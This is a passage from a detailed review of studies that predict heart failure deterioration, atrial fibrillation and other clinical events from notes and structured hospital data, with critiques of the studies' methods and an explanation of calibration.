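Late fusion combines the predictions of separate models. If a text model gives a patient a risk of 0.30 and a model using structured data gives 0.10, the average is 0.20. Stacking replaces the average with a small extra model that learns how much weight to give each prediction. Late fusion is easy to inspect, but it cannot learn that a particular phrase matters only when the creatinine is high.

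Researchers use these names inconsistently. In *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration*, López Alcaraz, López Moran and colleagues (2026) join the internal outputs of two networks and call it late fusion, although most people would call it intermediate fusion.

### Deaths after discharge from a Paris hospital

*Is Clinical Text Enough?* (El Khettari, Barthet and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on 2,254 heart failure stays in the cardiology department of one French hospital. The median age was 81. The outcome was death within three months of discharge, which followed about 11% of stays, or roughly 250. The inputs were notes written during the stay and 41 structured variables, selected from 115 collected at admission. The researchers trained each model on four fifths of the stays, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this with a different fifth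 each time until every stay had been tested.

The best AUROC was 0.758 for text alone, 0.790 for structured data alone and 0.838 for the two combined by stacking. In a paired comparison, combining them raised the AUROC by 0.043 over structured data alone (95% confidence interval 0.020 to 0.070).

That is a useful gain if it holds up, but 0.838 was the best of 16 results, from eight ways of combining the data with each of two French medical language models. Choosing the best result using the same 250 deaths that measure its performance will tend to overstate that performance. With the weaker model, only two of the eight combinations beat structured data alone, and by less than 0.01. One intermediate method scored 0.758 even with the better model, so adding the notes that way made the predictions worse. Simple averaging gave an AUROC of 0.796 but found only 9% of the deaths at the cutoff used.

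El Khettari and colleagues also tested whether picking out medical terms first helps. Their software marked 23 types of phrase, such as treatments and examinations, and added their embeddings to that of the whole note. With the better language model, the AUROC rose from 0.751 to 0.758 at best, and three of the five ways of adding the phrases lowered it slightly, although the paper reports a consistent improvement. The choice of language model mattered far more, since the other model scored 0.679 on the same notes without the marked phrases.

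The phrase-marking software was weakest on two types of phrase, "evolution" and "duration", with F1 scores of 0.50 or lower, against 0.78 overall. (F1 is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity, so it is high only if both are.) These types were rare, and the test used only ten notes corrected by a cardiologist. The weakness still matters because phrases like "was 1 last month" describe change over time, which defines worsening heart failure.

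Timing also complicates the comparison, because the structured variables came from admission while the notes covered the stay. A doctor's remark on day six that the swelling has not responded to diuretics, for example, contains information that was not available at admission. Part of text's apparent advantage may therefore come from later information. Giving the structured model the last laboratory values before discharge would show how much of the advantage this explains.

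### Prompted language models

El Khettari and colleagues also prompted three general or medical language models to answer 1 for death or 0 for survival. The models were small, with 4 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), because hospitals often lack the hardware for larger ones. They performed poorly, with a best F1 of 0.26 from a text-only prompt, compared with 0.48 for the best trained model that combined text and structured data.

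Most of the other prompted results were no better than giving every patient the same answer. Predicting death for every patient gives a sensitivity of 100% and a PPV equal to the base rate of 11%, for an F1 of about 0.198. Qwen2.5, one of the 7-billion-parameter models, did this when the researchers restricted it to the two permitted answers and gave it structured data, with or without the notes. Most of the other prompts that included structured data scored between 0.197 and 0.222. Mistral, the other 7-billion-parameter model, predicted no deaths on structured data, for an F1 of zero.

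A model with a low F1 may still rank patients well. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, gave a newer Qwen model with 8 billion parameters the discharge summaries of cancer patients and measured the probability it assigned to death within 90 days. With one wording of the question, the model predicted death for 69% of patients, although only 16% died, and its accuracy was 47%. Its AUROC was still 0.828, and a different wording raised that to 0.858. With a threshold for each type of cancer, fitted to other patients, accuracy rose to 86.5%, compared with 83.6% from predicting survival for everyone.

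The small models in the Paris study may likewise have encoded more information than their yes-or-no answers showed. This is uncertain because cancer differs from heart failure and the Paris notes were in French. El Khettari and colleagues did not calculate an AUROC for the prompted models because the models' text answers gave no scores to rank.

Zhan and colleagues found that the untrained model ranked patients about as well as two classifiers trained on hundreds of local notes, one using TF-IDF word counts and the other using embeddings. Showing the model five similar patients and their outcomes worsened the ranking, lowering AUROC by 0.034. A 32-billion-parameter version reached an AUROC of 0.871 from the note alone, and adding examples lowered that too.

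None of this measures the frontier models of late 2026, which are much larger and several generations newer than those in the Paris study. The newer comparisons mostly favour trained predictors, but few of them use notes:

- López Alcaraz and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 20 intensive care patients, using structured data. Each predicted four outcomes, including death in hospital and kidney dysfunction. Of the eight comparisons with a trained model, the language models won one, drew two and lost five. Four clinicians did about as badly, with two wins, five draws and nine losses in 16 comparisons. The trained model also had the ECG, which the clinicians saw and the language models did not.
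- *GLoC-EHR* (2026) reports that untrained language models fell far below every trained model in predicting death, long stays and readmission from hospital records converted to text. Asking them to reason step by step lowered their AUROC further.
- *REACT-LLM* (2025) compared six language models and five prompting strategies on seven outcomes in intensive care records. Worked examples raised the AUROC of some models by 0.06 to 0.08, unlike in the cancer study, but no strategy beat the trained models on any outcome.
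- *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) found that frontier models gave realistic survival estimates for cancer patients from short written descriptions, but still generally trailed models built for the task.

(In the first of these tests, 20 patients are too few to separate a good predictor from a slightly better one.)

*ClinicRealm* (2024) found that language models can outperform most conventional models when few training patients are available. A small hospital with 40 recorded heart failure deaths might therefore reasonably start with a prompted language model. Relying on a prompted model alone makes little sense for a hospital system with 100,000 stays.

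Hospitals can also combine a trained predictor with a language model's assessment. *Integrating Electronic Health Records and Large Language Models* uses this approach to predict whether a patient's last recorded visit includes a heart failure diagnosis. The combination beat every comparison model on two US intensive care databases. The fitted weights were about half each, which suggests that the language model contributed something the trained predictor lacked. The outcome was again the diagnosis, so the result is only weak evidence that the method can predict who will get worse in the next week.

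### Concept codes on general wards

A much larger study, *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (2025), found almost no benefit from notes. Kotula, Martin and colleagues developed models on 284,302 adults on general wards at the University of Chicago, and tested them on 248,055 at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The patients had all kinds of illness. Each prediction was of death or direct transfer to intensive care within the next 24 hours, and about 5% of patients had such an event during their stay.

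The structured data were 55 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' charted observations, which the model received as they changed. Software called cTAKES extracted concept codes from the notes, and 31,418 different codes appeared at both sites. Memory limits meant the model received only the 360 most recent unique codes at each prediction. The researchers combined the codes and structured data by intermediate fusion and tried five ways of representing the codes. Some used each code separately, and others grouped similar codes, which cut the number of inputs to about 1,100 to 1,200.

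The model using structured data alone had an AUROC of 0.870 at Wisconsin, as did the best of the five models with codes. The other four ranged from 0.859 to 0.867. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.199 without notes and between 0.158 and 0.208 with them. A poor choice of representation therefore lowered performance more than the best choice raised it. Calibration was also similar across the models with codes, as far as an overall error score can measure it.

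Kotula and colleagues suggest that their result may be because the codes repeat what the structured data already contain, or because they add more noise than information. They also note that they never used the raw text, so their result cannot show whether notes are useful.

The codes that most influenced one of the models included "nothing by mouth", "chemotherapy", "transplanted tissue" and "dialysis procedure". All four are plausible signs of a very ill patient, but they mostly describe the type of patient and change little from day to day. For example, a dialysis patient whose breathing gets worse on Thursday was already on dialysis on Monday.

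### Why notes helped in Paris and not in Wisconsin

The Paris and Wisconsin studies differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | El Khettari and colleagues | Kotula and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Heart failure | All ward patients |
| Outcome | Death within three months of discharge | Death or intensive care transfer within 24 hours |
| Form of the text | Embeddings of the notes | Concept codes |
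| Structured data | 41 variables from admission | 55 variables, updated during the stay |
| Test patients | Same hospital | Another hospital system |
| AUROC, structured data alone | 0.790 | 0.870 |
| AUROC, best with notes | 0.838 | 0.870 |

A third study makes it less likely that the gap is entirely due to external validation, where a model that has learned one hospital's writing habits may fail on another's. *Improving the Prognostic Evaluation Precision of Hospital Outcomes for Heart Failure* (2024) describes a model that predicts in-hospital death for heart failure patients in intensive care, using a gate to combine embeddings of admission notes with structured data. After training on 9,989 patients from one Boston hospital, the model had an AUROC of 0.849 on later patients from the same hospital and 0.767 on 7,432 patients from a database covering 208 US hospitals. Despite this large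 drop, the combined model still outperformed the text-only and structured-only versions in the outside hospitals.

Some of the drop coincided with missing text. The outside database had no "chief complaint" sections and lacked the physical examination for nearly a third of patients. The developers also used each patient's highest score across the chunks of a long note. That could raise the scores of patients with longer notes by chance, just as longer stays raise the maximum score in sepsis studies.

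The prediction horizon probably matters more. In the 24 hours before a patient goes to intensive care, the pulse, breathing rate and oxygen level are often already changing, and the structured data include all three. Three months before a death they may be normal, and the notes may be the only record that the patient can no longer manage the stairs. López Alcaraz and colleagues provide some support for this, since their model without ECG tracings had an AUROC of 0.893 for death within one day, 0.824 within 90 days and 0.811 within a year. If structured data predict less well at longer horizons, notes could add more there. But those patients were all in intensive care, and the study did not test notes at any horizon.

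A stronger structured baseline also leaves less room for notes to improve predictions, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the prediction horizon. Kotula and colleagues had updated vital signs and nurses' observations, while El Khettari and colleagues had values from admission. If the Wisconsin test had used only admission values, the codes might have looked much more useful, but only because the baseline was weaker.

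Converting text to codes surely loses information, as the pillow line shows, but the effect on accuracy is less clear. In the cancer notes that Zhan and colleagues used, a classifier trained on good embeddings had an AUROC 0.022 higher than one trained on word counts. A classifier trained on an older embedding scored 0.038 lower than the one trained on good embeddings, so it probably did worse than word counts too. If codes behave like word counts, raw text might have added one or two hundredths to the AUROC in Wisconsin, but this is a guess because the diseases and outcomes differ.

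The outcome being predicted may also matter. Transfer to intensive care depends on free beds and the patient's wishes as well as on illness. If the model predicts a combined outcome of death or transfer, a note recording a wish to avoid intensive care signals a higher chance of death but a lower chance of transfer.

The prediction horizon and the structured baseline seem to be the best explanations, and the loss from using codes instead of raw notes probably contributes. One experiment could largely settle the question by comparing raw notes, codes and no notes on the same patients, with the same up-to-date structured data, for outcomes at 24 hours and 90 days, and then repeating the test at another hospital. Neither study covers the right horizon for worsening heart failure, which often builds up over about a week.

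### Machine-written summaries as input

A patient with a long history may have more text than a model can accept, and much of it is copied. One remedy is to have a language model summarize the text, then base the prediction on the summary. Oss Boll, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DistillNote* on 64,734 notes from a Boston hospital. They trained three language models on the full notes and on each of three kinds of summary, then compared the results.

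| Input | Average words | AUROC across three models |
|---|---|---|
| Full note | 412 | 0.935–0.941 |
| Summary written in one step | 262 | 0.926–0.929 |
| Four one-sentence summaries | 195 | 0.916–0.926 |
| Summary of those four sentences | 87 | 0.873–0.917 |

The abstract describes the shortest summaries as about 20 times smaller than the notes, but a reduction from 412 words to 87 is about fivefold.

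Oss Boll and colleagues report that summaries kept 93% to 99% of the full notes' AUROC. These percentages understate the loss, because random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. For the model with the largest drop, the AUROC fell from 0.941 to 0.873, a loss of about 15% of its advantage over guessing. The area under the precision-recall curve also fell, from about 0.85 with full notes to between 0.76 and 0.80 with the shortest summaries.

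The larger limitation is that the task was to decide whether the patient had heart failure during the visit. A summary can preserve that with a few words of medical history, but detecting worsening depends on details that a summariser is likely to drop. For example, "The patient reports orthopnoea" accurately summarises the pillow line but omits the only part that shows a change. The researchers also made the input notes by cutting later sections out of discharge summaries, so the remaining text may include some hindsight that a doctor would not have at admission.

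More readable summaries were not necessarily more useful for prediction either. A language model acting as judge rated the shortest summaries highest for factual accuracy, although they were the least useful for prediction. Two clinicians compared pairs of summaries and preferred the one-step version to the shortest in 9 of 12 cases, for both relevance and usefulness in making decisions. A hospital that plans to feed summaries into a risk model would need to test whether they help predict that model's outcome. Ideally, the test would include some patients whose only warning is a change in a symptom.

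### Notes from home care

Home-care nursing notes are the most relevant notes for catching worsening heart failure early. Nurses visit patients between hospital stays, when fluid builds up, and record what patients tell them about sleep, swelling and missed tablets.

In *Identifying Heart Failure Symptoms and Poor Self-Management in Home Healthcare*, Chae, Song and colleagues built software to find such remarks in 2.3 million notes from a large agency in the north-eastern United States. They began with 12 symptoms and six kinds of poor self-management, such as missed medication. A program trained on the notes suggested other phrases nurses use for these, and three researchers with doctorates in nursing chose which to keep. Phrases for poor medication adherence included "ran out of lasix". Lasix is a brand name for furosemide, so the software could recognise a remark much like the one in the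 invented note.

The researchers checked about 20 flagged notes per category and found that 86% of the flags were correct on average. The figure was 94% for poor self-management and 82% for symptoms, with nausea and weight loss lowest at about 63% and 64%. Some errors came from negations the software missed, as in "tomorrowdenies sob", where a missing space hid the word "denies". The researchers did not measure how many remarks the software missed. Unlike the Kaiser rules, the vocabulary mixes symptoms with signs, for example by counting "crackles" as breathlessness.

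Nurses seldom record poor self-management. A related analysis described by Columbia Nursing covered 353,718 notes on 9,710 heart failure patients and found poor self-management in 758 of the patients, or 7.8%. Surely more than 8% of patients sometimes miss a dose or eat too much salt. A model can learn from the cases nurses record, but the lack of such a record is weak evidence that a patient is coping.

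Some studies go beyond finding remarks in notes and use the notes to predict events. *Clinical notes* (2022) reports that, for home-care patients in general, adding notes to structured data improved the prediction of emergency visits and hospital admissions. Between 10% and 25% of patients have one of these events during home care, and up to 40% of the events may be preventable. *Building a Time-Series Model to Predict Hospitalization Risks in Home Health Care* (2024) extends the approach to risks that change over time and compares prediction windows. Researchers have built similar models for home-care patients with heart failure, and *Developing a clinical decision support framework for integrating predictive models* (2025) considers how to fit them into nurses' routine work.

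At a base rate of 25%, the model in the earlier 1,000-patient example would have a PPV of about 73%, up from 30%. However, 25% is the upper figure for the share of patients who go to hospital during a whole period of home care. Far fewer go in the next four days, so an alert about those four days would have a much lower PPV.

These models also predict a broader event than worsening heart failure. A hospital admission for a broken hip counts the same as one for fluid in the lungs, while a patient whose nurse arranges a higher diuretic dose by telephone may not count at all. A model trained on admissions would learn to treat that patient's notes as a sign of low risk. Adding treatment changes at home to the labels, much as the Kaiser researchers extended their rules to clinic visits, would fix part of this problem.

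## Predicting arrhythmia from notes

Almost all models that predict arrhythmia from notes predict atrial fibrillation (AF), over periods from a few days in hospital to two years. Long prediction periods suit AF because it usually develops in a heart that has been changing for years, and doctors write about those changes before they diagnose AF.

An echocardiogram report may describe an enlarged left atrium, the upper chamber that receives blood from the lungs. A Holter monitor, a portable ECG recorder that patients wear for a day or more, may pick up extra beats from the upper chambers. A drug list that includes furosemide suggests the patient probably has heart failure, which often precedes atrial fibrillation. Palpitations appear in the history if the patient feels them. None of these findings can predict the day of the first episode. Researchers who want a warning minutes or hours ahead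 use ECG tracings instead, as Marelli, Gilon and colleagues do in *Short-Term Atrial Fibrillation Onset Prediction*.

### A risk score from discharge reports

*Pre-AF 13* (Shakhmatova, Kriukov and colleagues, 2026) used discharge reports from a cardiology centre in Moscow to predict a first diagnosis of atrial fibrillation (AF). The 17,562 patients were adults with cardiovascular disease, no known AF and more than one hospital stay between 2012 and 2019. Of these, 1,438 (8.2%) were diagnosed with AF at a later visit.

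Software turned each report into 73 features. Hand-written rules extracted features with predictable wording, such as age, diabetes and left atrial volume. Doctors listed the ways a report might express each feature, then checked the rule's errors and revised it, which took 8 to 15 rounds for the harder features. A language model trained on Russian medical text extracted drug names and two diagnoses, whose wording varies more. The software ignored negated mentions such as "ruled out stroke".

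The extraction worked well, with an average score of about 0.97 (a mixture of F1 scores and plain accuracy) on test sets of roughly 100 to 400 documents. The lowest score was 0.89, for the number of extra beats from the upper chambers in 24 hours. Errors in this count matter more because it separates patients who developed AF within 24 months from the rest better than most features do, with medians of 188 and 33. Left atrial volume differed less (68 ml against 60 ml). Among patients who developed AF, 27% took a loop diuretic, compared with 11% of the others.

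The prediction model's only input is the table of features. Every feature came from the reports, so the study can't show how much the reports add to a hospital's coded data.

Labelling was harder than extraction. Each prediction starts from one visit, and the 24-month window opens a week later, to keep out AF that was probably present already. The label then depends on when the patient came back:

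| After the visit | Label |
|---|---|
| AF first diagnosed at a visit inside the window | AF |
| Visits inside the window, none with AF | No AF |
| No visit inside the window, and no AF at the next one | No AF |
| No visit inside the window, but AF at the next one | Excluded |
| No later visit | Excluded |

The rules exclude patients who return after the window with AF, which is reasonable because nobody knows when it began. They keep patients who were away just as long but returned without AF, so of these late returners, only the possible cases are removed. Read literally, the rules also label someone "no AF" if they came back once after two months and never again.

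The 24-month analysis covers only 6,817 patients, 725 of them with AF (10.6%). The written rules don't explain so large a drop from 17,562, because all of these patients had more than one hospital stay. The researchers may also have excluded patients whose visits stopped before 24 months, which would be sensible, but the paper doesn't mention it.

Shakhmatova and colleagues put 84% of patients in the training set and 16% in the test set, with no patient in both. They compared their models with four older risk scores that use facts such as age, blood pressure and previous heart disease.

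| 24-month prediction | AUROC, training patients | AUROC, test patients |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, 73 features | 0.970 | 0.735 |
| Pre-AF 13, 13 features | 0.900 | 0.725 |
| Linear model behind a paper score | 0.676 | 0.643 |
| MHS | 0.689 | 0.640 |
| HAVOC | 0.662 | 0.596 |
| CHARGE-AF | 0.654 | 0.595 |
| C2HEST | 0.607 | 0.528 |

The fall from 0.970 to 0.735 is mostly overfitting, as the paper acknowledges. The model learned quirks of the training patients that did not recur in new ones. The test patients were evidently also harder to rank, because the four older scores, which were not fitted to these patients, still did 0.05 to 0.08 worse on the test set. This accounts for perhaps a quarter of the fall.

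The test result still counts, because the model had never seen those patients. If AF was equally common in both sets, the test set had about 115 cases, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.05 either way. The difference between using 73 features and 13 is therefore too small to be meaningful, but the improvement over the older scores is probably real. Those scores were weak comparisons, though. More than 80% of these patients had high blood pressure, so giving points for it does little to distinguish them. The area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.233, about twice what guessing would give at this base rate.

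The researchers also made Pre-AF 9, a version that doctors can add up by hand. They report that about 7% of patients in its lowest band and 36% in its highest developed AF, but the highest figure comes from four of only 11 people. The linear model behind Pre-AF 9 had an AUROC of 0.643, and the older MHS score reached 0.640 without text extraction.

One of the 13 features, clopidogrel use, may predict AF less well in other hospitals. Patients on clopidogrel, which prevents clots after a stent, developed AF less often. According to the paper, the drug may protect the heart directly, or these patients may get closer care. A model can use the association either way, but if closer care explains it, it could disappear in a hospital that follows its patients differently. Nobody has yet published an external validation of the model.

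### AF after a stroke

After an ischaemic stroke (one caused by a blocked artery), doctors want to know whether atrial fibrillation (AF) was responsible, because an anticoagulant could then prevent another stroke. Long heart monitoring finds more AF than a single ECG, but hospitals can't offer it to everyone. A model could help them choose who gets it.

Sung, Sung and colleagues (2022), in *Automated risk assessment of newly detected atrial fibrillation poststroke*, found that adding notes to structured data improved prediction. They trained models on stroke patients admitted to Chia-Yi Christian Hospital in Taiwan up to 2016, then tested them on 1,492 later patients, of whom 87 (5.8%) had newly detected atrial fibrillation over a median of ten months. The text was the history that a doctor writes on admission, with the words "paroxysmal", "atrial" and "fibrillation" removed. The C-index,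 which is like the AUROC but accounts for when each event happened, was 0.738 for text alone, 0.791 for structured data alone and 0.840 for both together.

The gain came from words that reflected stroke severity. "Unit" raised the predicted risk because it came from "intensive care unit", and "middle" because it came from "middle cerebral artery infarction". Both phrases usually mean a severe stroke, and severe strokes are more often due to AF. The structured data included age, sex, body mass index, vital signs and blood tests, but no measure of stroke severity. The text filled that gap, though a standard severity score might have done so too. An existing risk score that uses only age and stroke severity reached 0.779.

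Chen, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Prediction of Atrial Fibrillation in Patients With Ischemic Stroke*, gave the structured model much more information, including stroke severity and echocardiogram measurements. They tried to predict AF during the hospital stay, using patients from the same hospital and from another in Taiwan, Landseed International Hospital. The text came from the presenting complaint, the history and brain scan reports. They excluded patients whose AF was already known or was found on admission, and those missing either text or structured data, which left 1,226 patients at Landseed and 1,072 at Chia-Yi.

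| | Structured data | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested at Landseed, best AUROC | 0.896 | 0.674 | 0.885 |
| Trained at Landseed, tested at Chia-Yi: LightGBM | 0.781 | – | 0.795 |
| Trained at Landseed, tested at Chia-Yi: CatBoost | 0.789 | – | 0.788 |
| Trained at Landseed, tested at Chia-Yi: XGBoost | 0.781 | – | 0.775 |

(LightGBM, CatBoost and XGBoost are similar methods that combine many small decision trees.)

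Adding text made little difference when models trained at Landseed were tested at Chia-Yi. It improved one of the three models by 0.014 and slightly worsened the other two. Models trained at Chia-Yi on combined text and structured data scored between 0.662 and 0.832 at Landseed, but the paper gives no structured-only results for comparison.

The Landseed figures are also very uncertain. Only 86 patients there had AF, and the researchers kept a fifth of the data for testing. That leaves about 17 AF cases, too few to distinguish 0.896 from 0.885. The text-only figure of 0.674 is the highest from 144 combinations of text method, classifier and way of balancing the data, many of which scored below 0.5. The best of 144 models guessing at random could score about that high, so this part of the study provides almost no evidence that the text had predictive value.

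Chen and colleagues suggest that the strong structured predictors left little for text to add. That fits the difference from the earlier Chia-Yi study, and it matches the Wisconsin result for general deterioration, where concept codes added nothing to rich structured data. (Like the Moscow team, they altered the proportion of AF cases in training for many of their models, which distorts the predicted probabilities.)

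### When a prescription counts as AF

Atrial fibrillation was present in 7% of the Landseed patients and 32.6% of those at Chia-Yi. The two hospitals are in the same country and the same exclusions were applied at both, so the nearly fivefold difference makes it unclear what the label measured.

Chen and colleagues counted a patient as having AF if any of eight criteria applied. Two were a stroke registry entry and a diagnosis code. Four were AF keywords in Holter reports, heart ultrasound reports, later ECG reports, and clinical narratives, including the discharge summary. The last two were prescriptions for an antiarrhythmic drug, such as amiodarone, and for an oral anticoagulant.

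Doctors prescribe anticoagulants for AF, clots in the legs or lungs, and mechanical heart valves, and they also use amiodarone for ventricular arrhythmias. A stroke patient with a normal heart rhythm who takes an anticoagulant for a leg clot would therefore count as an AF case. The keyword searches could add other false cases. The paper describes how the software marked negations in the model's input but mentions no such step for the label, so "Holter: no AF" might count as AF.

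Results from the same hospital suggest that Chen and colleagues' label for new AF was too broad. Sung and colleagues found 319 new cases among about 5,400 Chia-Yi patients admitted between 2007 and 2020, with up to a year of follow-up. Chen and colleagues counted 350 among 1,072 patients from the same years, during the hospital stay alone. Patients who had a full set of tests may well have had more AF than average, but that could hardly explain finding more cases than the earlier study, which had five times as many patients. Some of the 350 probably had already known AF, and others may not have had it at all.

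The label also overlaps with the inputs. One of the more important inputs was the INR, a clotting test that doctors use to adjust the dose of warfarin, an anticoagulant. A patient who takes warfarin for a mechanical valve arrives with a raised INR, receives warfarin in hospital and so gets the AF label. A prediction of AF may then count as correct when the model has only detected warfarin use.

The most important input, the E/A ratio, may have a similar problem. It compares two waves of blood flowing into the left ventricle during an echocardiogram. The second wave comes from the contraction of the atrium, so it disappears during AF and the ratio can't be measured properly. Inputs could come from any time in the first 72 hours, and an ultrasound report that mentioned AF was enough for the label, so one scan on day two could supply both the abnormal measurement and the label. The researchers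 filled in missing values from similar patients, which would hide part of this signal.

The paper does not report how many patients qualified through a prescription alone. Repeating the analysis without the two drug criteria, and with only inputs from before the first sign of AF, would show how much of the 0.896 remains.

Prescriptions are still useful for finding cases that codes miss. *The Application of Deep Learning Tools on Medical Reports* (García-Olea, Domingo-Aldama et al., 2025) describes an audit at a hospital in Bilbao in which 23% of coded new AF cases were false. A cross-check against patients who had started an anticoagulant suggested that the codes also missed 26% of AF episodes. The audit used prescriptions as a reason to recheck the record, which is a safer use of them.

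### Recurrence after a first episode

The Bilbao group wants to predict whether atrial fibrillation will return, because the answer affects whether a doctor tries to restore a normal rhythm or only slows the heart rate. An earlier model of theirs, built on coded data, had an AUROC of 0.71. García-Olea and colleagues expected cleaner data to raise that figure. They added that a lower result would mean recurrence was harder to predict than they had thought, and that poor data could make models look too good.

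In *Early Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Recurrence*, Domingo-Aldama, Merino Prado and colleagues (2025) combined coded data with facts extracted from discharge reports to predict any AF between one month and two years after the first episode. Their best AUROC was 0.65, down from the earlier 0.71, using TabPFN, a model pretrained on millions of artificial tables. With 278 test patients, the difference could be due to chance, but the result provides no evidence that better data would make the task easy.

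The model was about 65% accurate, but atrial fibrillation (AF) returned in 64% of the test patients, so predicting recurrence for everyone would have been almost as accurate. At the chosen threshold, the model caught 80% of recurrences but also flagged 63% of the patients whose AF did not return. It performed better than three clinical scores, one of which doctors use mainly to estimate stroke risk in people who already have AF.

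Domingo-Aldama, Merino Prado and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Early Disease Prediction Via Structured and Unstructured Clinical Data*, then trained the same kind of model with and without the reports to measure what they add. Adding the reports raised the average share of patients with a given treatment on record from 1.7% to 45%. It also made left atrial size, which the coded system did not hold, available for 42% of patients.

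Predictions improved much less than the data did. Accuracy rose from 0.65 to 0.66, and the Matthews correlation coefficient (1 for perfect predictions, 0 for guesses unrelated to the outcome) rose from 0.11 to 0.20. The paper emphasises that the coefficient nearly doubled, but 0.20 is still a weak correlation. The test again had only 278 patients. They appear to be the same patients as in the 2025 study, since the clinical scores' results match to four decimal places, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

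In the 2026 study, the outcome, "progression", includes AF that never stopped in patients with persistent or permanent AF. The type of AF was one of the variables. A patient whose first report already describes permanent AF is almost by definition a positive case, which should make the task easier.

The timing of the inputs may also have helped the models. The extraction method that García-Olea and colleagues describe accepts echocardiogram results from up to three months after the first episode, but recurrence is counted from one month after it. If the later studies kept the three-month limit, some inputs date from after the recurrence they were supposed to predict.

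### More monitoring finds more AF

All these labels depend on someone having recorded a heart rhythm. If two patients have the same silent AF and only one wears a Holter monitor, the data will contain one case and one apparently healthy patient.

Sung and colleagues note that clinicians at Chia-Yi detected AF almost entirely through standard ECGs and 24-hour Holter recordings. They found new AF in 5.8% of their test patients, and cite research in which successive rounds of monitoring found AF in up to 24% of people after a stroke or a brief, stroke-like attack. The two figures are not directly comparable, but ordinary care surely misses many cases.

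Uneven testing, known as detection bias, can make a model look more accurate than it is. Doctors order longer monitoring for patients who are old, have a large left atrium or complain of palpitations, and the model uses the same facts to predict AF. AF is then found more often in these patients partly because they were tested more, so the AUROC partly measures how well the model predicts whom doctors will test. In the Chia-Yi study, the word "electrocardiogram" in the admission history raised the predicted risk, perhaps because it marked patients whose doctors were already considering heart problems. The bias can also make a model look less accurate, since some patients counted as false positives may have undiagnosed AF.

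Khurshid, Reeder and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort design and natural language processing to reduce bias*, showed how much the choice of patients matters. They drew two overlapping groups from one Massachusetts hospital network: 174,644 people who saw a primary care doctor regularly, and 501,272 people selected only for having enough data to calculate a risk score. The five-year risk of atrial fibrillation was 5.8% in the primary care group and 6.9% in the larger one.

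Diagnoses of AF also jumped soon after follow-up began in the larger group, but not in the primary care group. Khurshid and colleagues suspect that many of these people already had AF and that the network only recorded it later. They also think that people with complete data are often those whose doctors had reason to test them. However, some of the extra risk may be real, because heart failure was more common in the larger group (3.3% against 1.9%).

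The score ranked patients equally well in both groups (AUROC 0.78), but its probabilities were less accurate in the larger group. The AUROC did not show this difference.

Leaving out patients whose rhythm nobody checked is only a partial solution, because the model then learns only from people who came back and had an ECG. When the Bilbao researchers labelled recurrence, they dropped patients whose reports contained neither a new AF episode nor evidence of a normal rhythm, which reduced the group from 2,861 patients to 1,508. About 64% of the remaining patients had a recurrence. The true rate among all 2,861 would be about 34% if none of the dropped patients had a recurrence, and about 81% if all of them did.

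Detection bias also makes published models hard to compare. *Novel predictors of late recurrence after catheter ablation for atrial fibrillation*, a review of AF after ablation (a procedure that scars small areas of the heart to block faulty signals), lists differences in how closely patients were monitored among the reasons that an AUROC above 0.80 in one study may not mean a better model. The best remedy would be to give the same monitoring to a sample of patients at every level of predicted risk, including the lowest. That costs money, but without it nobody can tell how many cases the model misses.

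### Ventricular arrhythmia and cardiac arrest

Studies of ventricular arrhythmia comparable to those on AF are hard to find. The published work using text mostly identifies events that have already happened. *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes on Chronic Diseases* mentions software that found arrhythmia events in Italian medical reports. *Automated Extraction of Fluoropyrimidine Treatment and Treatment-Related Toxicities from Clinical Notes* (2025) searches for heart damage from fluoropyrimidines, a group of cancer drugs, using keywords that include ventricular fibrillation and cardiac arrest.

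Those keywords would make a poor label for a prediction model. The list for "arrhythmia" includes both "Afib" and "Ventricular Fibrillation", so a match could mean a rhythm the patient has had for years or one that can kill within minutes. "Cardiac arrest" has its own list, but bleeding or a lack of oxygen can also cause an arrest that doesn't start with a ventricular arrhythmia. Researchers would need the rhythm tracing to separate these cases. They would also need an accurate time for the event, which staff often record afterwards.

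The rarity of dangerous arrhythmias is another obstacle. If one in 1,000 ward patients had a dangerous ventricular arrhythmia within a day, a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would send about 125 alerts for each case it caught. Developing the model would also be slow, since a hospital with 50,000 patients a year might have only a few dozen cases in that time.

Notes contain facts that could help a model identify patients to monitor, such as a low ejection fraction, an unexplained faint, a relative who died suddenly or a new drug known to disturb the heart's rhythm. General deterioration models cover some of the same patients, because they predict death or transfer to intensive care, and many cardiac arrests end in one of these. But sepsis, bleeding and respiratory failure can lead to the same outcomes, so a good overall AUROC does not show whether the models can predict dangerous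 arrhythmias.

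## Measuring and correcting calibration

Most studies so far compare models by AUROC, but a doctor deciding whether a stroke patient needs long heart monitoring also wants to know whether the risk of atrial fibrillation (AF) is 5% or 40%. A model can rank patients well and still get that risk badly wrong, so its calibration needs a separate test.

### Measuring calibration on 1,000 patients

For simplicity, suppose another model assigns one of only three risks to each of the 1,000 heart failure patients from the earlier example, 50 of whom have a worsening heart failure event within 30 days.

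| Predicted risk | Patients | Events expected | Events observed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 700 | 21 | 7 | 1% |
| 23% | 200 | 46 | 18 | 9% |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 25 | 25% |
| Total | 1,000 | 117 | 50 | 5% |

Calibration in the large compares the average predicted risk with the overall event rate. The predictions add up to 117 events but only 50 occur, so the expected-to-observed ratio is 117/50, or 2.34. (Some papers report the inverse, which is 0.43 here.)

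A calibration curve shows which predicted risks are too high or too low. It plots the observed rate against the predicted risk, usually after sorting patients into ten groups by predicted risk. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal, and all three points in this example fall below it.

The intercept and slope summarise the curve in two numbers. They use odds, p/(1 − p), so a risk of 50% has odds of 1 and a risk of 25% has odds of 1/3. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Researchers fit this line to the patients' outcomes:

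log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

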